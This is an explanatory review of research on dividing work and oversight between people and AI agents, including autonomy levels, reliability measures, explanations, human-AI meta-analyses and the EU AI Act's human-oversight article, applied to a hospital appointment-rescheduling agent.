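In 2019, Jurriaan van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson proposed team design patterns to help designers sketch and compare ways of dividing work. In the hospital, for example, a clerk could approve every move, or the agent could move routine patients and refer the rest. Performance differed between patterns like these in the triage experiments, but the experiments did not test whether using patterns helps designers build better teams.

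A pattern can also specify which explanations suit a person's role. Kap (2022), in *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, tested this with 46 people who led a simulated search-and-rescue team. The agent gave one group the types of explanation that people in an earlier survey had preferred for a team leader, and gave the other group types picked at random. Leaders trusted and understood the agent more when the explanations suited their role, but team performance and situation awareness did not improve significantly. Random explanations are a weak comparison, because one sensible style used throughout might have worked just as well.

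Coactive design starts from interdependence. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, ask designers to list each part of a job, who can do it and who could help. Some help is essential, as when a robot cannot lift an object alone. Other help is optional but useful, such as a warning that a colleague is running late. From this list, the designer works out how to make the agent:

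- observable, so that people can see what it is doing and what it knows
- predictable, so that they can plan around its actions
- directable, so that they can influence what it does.

These requirements apply in both directions, since the agent also has to be able to interpret and respond to people. The aim is to meet each requirement well enough for the task, because too much information can also cause problems. For the appointments, the analysis might look like this:

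| Part of the job | Agent alone | How people can help | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find free slots | Reliable | They can add little | Staff can see and change the chosen slot |
| Judge who can wait | Often right, but records may be incomplete | A clinician can correct mistakes | The agent always refers certain cases, and the clinician can block a move |
| Agree on a new time | Impossible | The patient has to reply | Staff can see who has not replied and phone them |

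The main evidence for coactive design comes from a robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The method's developers were on a team that remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Their team placed first out of 26 with 52 points, while the runner-up scored 39.

One task was to pick up a hose. The team first recorded a successful sequence of movements and had the robot repeat it, but the robot could not detect whether it had gripped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check. Playing the sequence one step at a time let the operator see mistakes but not correct them. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip a step. The team ran 50 such sequences over five attempts at the task, and half needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

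The contest shows that the approach can work in a difficult setting, but it was not a controlled comparison, and the winning team may also have had better engineers or a better walking algorithm. The contest is more useful as evidence for keeping rarely used controls. Operators used a simplified control for 99% of their commands to the robot's arms, but the team would have failed three of the five attempts without direct control of individual joints. Similarly, hospital staff may need a way to book an unusual appointment by hand, even if they hardly ever use it.

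### Guidelines and levels of involvement

Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi et al., 2019) covers a wider range of products and condenses more than 150 recommendations from research and industry into 18 guidelines. Several apply directly to the appointment agent. It should make clear how well it works, do less when it is uncertain about what the user wants, make its mistakes easy to correct, and tell users when its abilities change.

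Forty-nine design practitioners looked for examples of the guidelines being followed or broken in 20 AI products. This tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant, but not whether following them improved people's decisions. The guidelines also do not cover whether a clerk should approve each move.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) addresses that question more directly, with a scale of five levels defined by the role left to the user. The last column applies these levels to the hospital.

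| Level and user's role | What the user can do | Appointment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Direct the work and ask for help when needed | A clerk moves patients and asks the agent for free slots |
| 2. Collaborator | Share the planning and work, and take over at any time | The clerk and agent divide the patients between them |
| 3. Consultant | Give advice and request changes | The agent asks which clinics to fill first, then moves patients |
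| 4. Approver | Approve specified actions and help when the agent is stuck | The agent asks only before delaying an urgent patient |
| 5. Observer | Read a log and switch the agent off | The agent moves everyone |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still ask before every action, and a simple one can work alone on a narrow task. They recommend making the user an operator for high-stakes work that requires expertise and an approver for work with many low-stakes decisions. They think full autonomy may be justified if human involvement would make the results worse, or if the agent works in a closed environment where its mistakes cannot affect the outside world.

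These recommendations are based on examples rather than experiments. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that approvers may stop paying attention, and leave open how to prevent this. A single level can also be too coarse for a whole system, as with the older ten-level scale. For example, the hospital might want level 4 for routine check-ups and level 1 for urgent patients.

They propose testing an agent first with no help, then with gradually more, until it reaches a chosen accuracy. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This would be useful to know, but it is closer to a measure of capability than to a design decision. The hospital would still have to decide how much involvement it wants. Organisations have begun to use the levels anyway. For example, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

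### Changing autonomy as conditions change

Under adaptive autonomy, an agent's level of autonomy can change with the circumstances. For example, an agent might move routine patients on its own on most days but ask about every move after a software update. The idea is old, but Wang and colleagues found in their review of human-agent teams that researchers often neglect adaptability. Johnson and colleagues warn that it is hard to know what to adjust and when, and that a change can affect the rest of the team in unexpected ways.

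One option is to base an agent's autonomy on its measured reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends requiring more reliability from agents that act without review. It argues that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting on its own.

Their measures go beyond the success rate. To measure consistency, they run each task five times and calculate:

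Consistency = average over all tasks of (2 × share of successful runs − 1)²

A task that succeeds in every run scores 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A task that always fails also scores 1, because the result never varies, so a hospital would also need to check accuracy.

The researchers tested 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and on customer-service tasks such as changing bookings. Accuracy rose over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but they became better at distinguishing their successes from their failures only on the customer-service tasks.

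An agent needs that ability to decide for itself when to ask. Suppose the appointment agent is right for 90% of patients and reports 90% confidence in every decision. Its confidence is accurate on average, but it doesn't show staff which patients to check.

Demanding more reliability as autonomy increases is sensible, but nobody has tested this recommendation on teams of people and agents, and it has no threshold for how much reliability is enough. Rabanser and colleagues also treat human review as a safeguard that makes less reliable agents acceptable. That safeguard depends on people noticing errors, which Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do.

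Explanations could adapt too. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes using brain activity, heart signals and eye movements to estimate an operator's stress, workload and trust. The agent would then give short summaries to someone who is overloaded and more guidance to someone new to the task. The paper doesn't test this with users. Its suggestion that the AI could offer "reassuring explanations to recover trust" when it performs badly seems risky, because reassurance could lead to over-reliance if the agent really has become less reliable.

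### How much a team needs to know

Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, tested how an agent's autonomy interacts with how much it explains. Each of the 44 participants, most of whom had some IT experience, set up a simulated computer network with an AI teammate. The participant connected the cables and the AI configured the devices. The AI was actually a researcher following a script, but participants did not know this until afterwards.

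The AI asked half the participants for permission before every action, and told the other half what it would do and went ahead. Everyone did one exercise with an AI that showed its commands and explained why it used them, and another with an AI that reported only when it was starting and finishing a task.

| Average rating (1–5) | More explanation | Less explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1.77 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
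| Competence | 1.67 | 1.84 | 0.02 |

People rated the AI that explained less as more trustworthy and more competent. Autonomy had no significant effect on either rating, although the paper states at one point that the more autonomous AI seemed more competent. Explanations also did not significantly affect how well people felt they understood the AI's actions or kept track of them. Only 14% asked for further explanation.

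Hauptman and colleagues suggest that frequent messages interrupted people and made the AI seem less independent. The task was also simple enough to need little explanation. Both explanations are plausible, but the ratings are odd. On the published scale, 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree", so people apparently disagreed that either AI was trustworthy or competent. The paper does not discuss why. If someone accidentally reversed the scale, people actually preferred the AI that explained more. Even if the scores are correct, they differ by less than a fifth of a point, and they don't measure whether people's trust was calibrated.

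Twelve of the participants later joined one of two design sessions. They imagined working on a university's IT help team with an AI whose autonomy decreased as it responded to a security incident. Most rejected a simple rule linking the amount of explanation to the level of autonomy. From the discussions, the researchers identified four things that affect how much a team needs to know:

- how confident the AI is in its decision
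- how complex the task is and how familiar people are with it
- how risky the action is
- whether people can check the explanation later.

Participants wanted explanations in the tools they already used, such as the system for logging IT problems. They also wanted the AI to consider what people already knew, since repeated explanations would be annoying.

The researchers recommend that an agent estimate a task's risk and complexity, then adjust how much it explains. They would also allow it more autonomy if it keeps a written record of its reasons, because people have less time to question a fast-moving agent while it works.

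For the appointments, the agent would show a short reason beside each risky move and keep a searchable record of the rest. The first recommendation fits the search-and-rescue experiment in which an agent could leave out familiar reasons with little loss. The second is weaker, because a record helps a hospital find out why a patient waited too long but does not prevent the delay. A record justifies giving the agent more autonomy only if someone can find and correct a mistake in time.

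The recommendations come mainly from what twelve people said they would want. Hauptman and colleagues did not build an agent that followed them.

### Should a person always be involved?

All these rules leave some role for a person, but adding a person does not always improve the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

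The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the average human-AI combination at about the 41st percentile of scores for the better one working alone.

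| Type of task or comparison | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Decisions | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creating content did not differ significantly from zero, since it came from only 34 results, but the difference between creating content and making decisions was significant. Explanations and information about the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

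Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to reject the AI's advice.

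The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new studies and updates the analysis. It covers only generative AI, so it tests whether the pattern holds for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies also tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 but remains significant when unusual experiments are excluded.

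In the update, unlike in the earlier analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained itself. They also gained more when they and the AI did different parts of a task, and teams that divided the work this way compared more favorably with whichever of the two performed better alone. These findings are exploratory, because studies that use explanations or divide the work may differ in other ways. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

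Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that adding a person does not always improve average performance. They do not justify removing people from every decision that an AI makes better on average, because standard measures such as accuracy may give a dangerous mistake no more weight than a trivial one, and they leave out accountability. Using the better of two measured scores as the benchmark also makes it slightly too high, because that score may be partly due to luck.

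In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but far from statistically significant. The analyses are therefore mainly a warning about having people review complete decisions, and other ways of dividing the work may work better.

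### What European law asks for

The law may require human oversight whether or not it raises average performance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
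- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, however, it normally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. It does not specify how a designer should show that oversight is effective.

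The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk uses listed in its annex, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states must also approve any postponement, so a hospital should check the dates in the current text of the Act.

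Whether Article 14 covers the appointment agent depends on what the agent does. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage but probably doesn't include moving routine appointments. An agent that judges medical urgency might count as a medical device and fall under Article 14 for that reason. The hospital could need legal advice to know which rule applies.

### Applying the rules to the appointments

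The rules lead to much the same basic design. The agent can search for free slots without a person repeating the work. Staff need to see what it has changed and be able to correct it. A clinician should have a say when a delay could cause serious harm, because those are also the cases where the clinician is most likely to know something the agent doesn't.

The design rules conflict over whether the hospital clerk should approve every change the agent proposes to the schedule. Requiring approval gives the hospital a clear record of who agreed to what. But if the agent is better than the clerk at scheduling patients, the meta-analyses suggest that the clerk's changes could make the schedule worse. Dividing the work looks more promising, provided the agent can identify the patients who need a clinician.

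Suppose six of the 40 patients should not wait, and the agent recognises five of them. If a proper check takes three minutes, a clinician could check those five in 15 minutes but would miss the sixth. Checking all 40 would take two hours. The hospital could instead require the agent to refer everyone with a suspected cancer or an unread test result, however confident it is that they can wait. If that covers 12 patients, the checks would take 36 minutes. The sixth patient would be checked only if their record shows one of those two criteria.

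Adaptability also conflicts with predictability. If the agent asks before moving a patient on Monday but moves a similar one without asking on Tuesday, staff cannot easily plan around it. A reasonable compromise is to change its autonomy only between working days and tell staff beforehand. This follows Microsoft's advice to notify users of changes, but if the agent's reliability falls during the day, its autonomy can't be adjusted until that day ends.

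None of the rules specifies how reliable the agent must be before the hospital stops checking routine moves. The hospital could get a number from the act-or-ask thresholds for calendar assistants, but only if it put a value on a delayed diagnosis. It could also remove review in phases, as Utah plans to do for prescriptions, which would give it time to collect evidence, but it would still have to choose a minimum reliability.

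The rules also give little guidance about the patients. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, here the clerk. A schedule that the clerk and the doctor both approve can still fail if nobody asks the patients, who may have arranged time off work or transport for their original appointments and may not see a text message about the new ones.
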